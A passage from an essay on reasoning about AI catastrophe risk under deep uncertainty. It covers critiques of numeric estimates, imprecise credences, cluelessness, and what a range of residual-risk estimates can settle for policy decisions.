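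Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that figures communicate as well as Carlsmith hopes. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before they called anyone a techno-optimist. They think that experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and that policymakers then take only a vague fear from the numbers.

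This is a strong argument against resting a costly policy on a single figure, but it does not show that a government can manage without estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied that if forecasts are as unreliable as the two say, they cannot be confident of this. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high.

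Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately examine only why estimates might be too high, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. But low estimates need the same scrutiny, because a claim that a risk has fallen 200-fold, as in the language-agent case, could persuade people to drop a safeguard.

### Sets of credences

Some philosophers and statisticians reject the choice between assigning a single probability and assigning none. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga asks how confident anyone should be that the next item will be toothpaste. It seems odd to insist on 27.3% or any other single figure.

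James Joyce, another philosopher, proposes that a person's state of belief in such a case is a set of credences. He compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence and updates it on new evidence in the ordinary way, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. Joyce mainly argues that a single number cannot reflect how much evidence supports it. Someone might give 50% to heads both for a coin they have tossed a thousand times and for a bent coin they have never seen, but the two states of belief are very different. A set can reflect this difference by containing only 50% for the familiar coin and a wide range for the bent one.

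The statistician Peter Walley developed the mathematics in 1991 and tied it to betting. Someone's lower probability is the most they would pay for a ticket that pays £1 if a claim is true, and their upper probability is the least they would sell it for. These two prices are the same for someone with a precise credence. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% would buy at under 10p, sell at over 80p, and refuse to trade in between.

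Elga objects that this permits bad choices. Suppose someone's credences in a claim run from 10% to 80%, and they are offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. At a credence of *p*, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average, which is positive when *p* is below 60%. The second is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 40%. Anyone with a single credence will therefore want at least one of them. But the first bet loses money on average at credences above 60%, and the second at credences below 40%, so a person who requires a bet to be favorable at every credence in their range may refuse both and give up the $5.

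Defenders reply that someone who knows about both offers should judge them as a package, and the whole committee approves of the package. Elga answers that a person who has refused the first bet must then treat the second differently from someone who was never offered the first, although the bet and the evidence are the same. The dispute is still open, but it is about how to act on a set of probabilities and does not affect Joyce's point about describing the evidence.

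Another drawback of very wide sets is that evidence hardly narrows them. If a person's credences in the difficulty premise run from 1% to 99%, evidence with a Bayes factor of 16 against the premise still leaves them with a range of 0.06% to 86%. The same evidence would lower Carlsmith's credence from 40% to 4%.

### Cluelessness

A set of credences may not even determine whether an action helps, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. For example, funding research on language agents might make AGI safer, but it might also make AI agents useful sooner, bring AGI forward and leave less time for other safety work. In an influential 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves distinguishes cases like this one, where there are real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, from cases where the unknown effects have no particular direction and seem to cancel out.

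People who cannot defend a number often say instead that one option just seems better overall. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that these intuitive comparisons are no more reliable than the numbers. An intuition about an action's total effects is reliable only if it properly accounts for outcomes that nobody has thought of, and people have never had feedback on such judgements.

Carlsmith's remark about bets is a partial answer, since someone who refuses to compare the options still ends up taking one of them. But the remark doesn't show that the option they took was a good one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim is easier to defend because it is narrower. They say that a particular route to catastrophe is less probable if developers build AGI as language agents. Someone can accept this while having no idea whether promoting language agents is good on the whole.

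### What a range can decide

Suppose "very substantial" may mean a reduction by any factor from 2 to 10 and "moderate" by any factor from 4/3 to 2, and nobody can say which values are more likely. The two mappings then give the lowest and highest remaining risk, so it could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.9%.

The range is precise enough for some decisions, such as whether to prefer language agents to a riskier design, but not for others. Language agents remove 9.8 percentage points of risk at one end of the range and 8.0 at the other. The two mappings therefore differ only 1.2-fold on the risk removed, although they differ 37.5-fold on the risk that remains. A developer who would accept the drawbacks of language agents for an eight-point reduction does not need to know what "very substantial" means to choose them.

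Decisions about the remaining risk are harder. Suppose that a further safeguard would halve it, and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The safeguard would save 2 million lives on average at the low end and 74 million at the high end. If a government values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the safeguard is worth about $20 trillion at the low end and $740 trillion at the high end.

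| Question | At 0.05% | At 1.85% | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the remaining risk below 5%? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it below 1 in 1,000? | yes | no | no |
| Is it greater than the 0.074% chance that superforecasters gave extinction from nuclear war by 2100? | no | yes | no |
| Is a safeguard that halves it worth $1 trillion? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the same safeguard worth $50 trillion? | no | yes | no |

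Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the last two rows, because multiplying billions of lives by a small probability can justify almost any expense, and here the probability is a guess. The "yes" for $1 trillion also depends on the 9.88% baseline being roughly right. If the baseline were 0.29%, the figure implied by the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's last four premises, the low end would fall to 0.0015%. The safeguard would then be worth about $0.6 trillion at the low end, and the decision would no longer be settled.

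People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers facing humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their forecasts of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answers.
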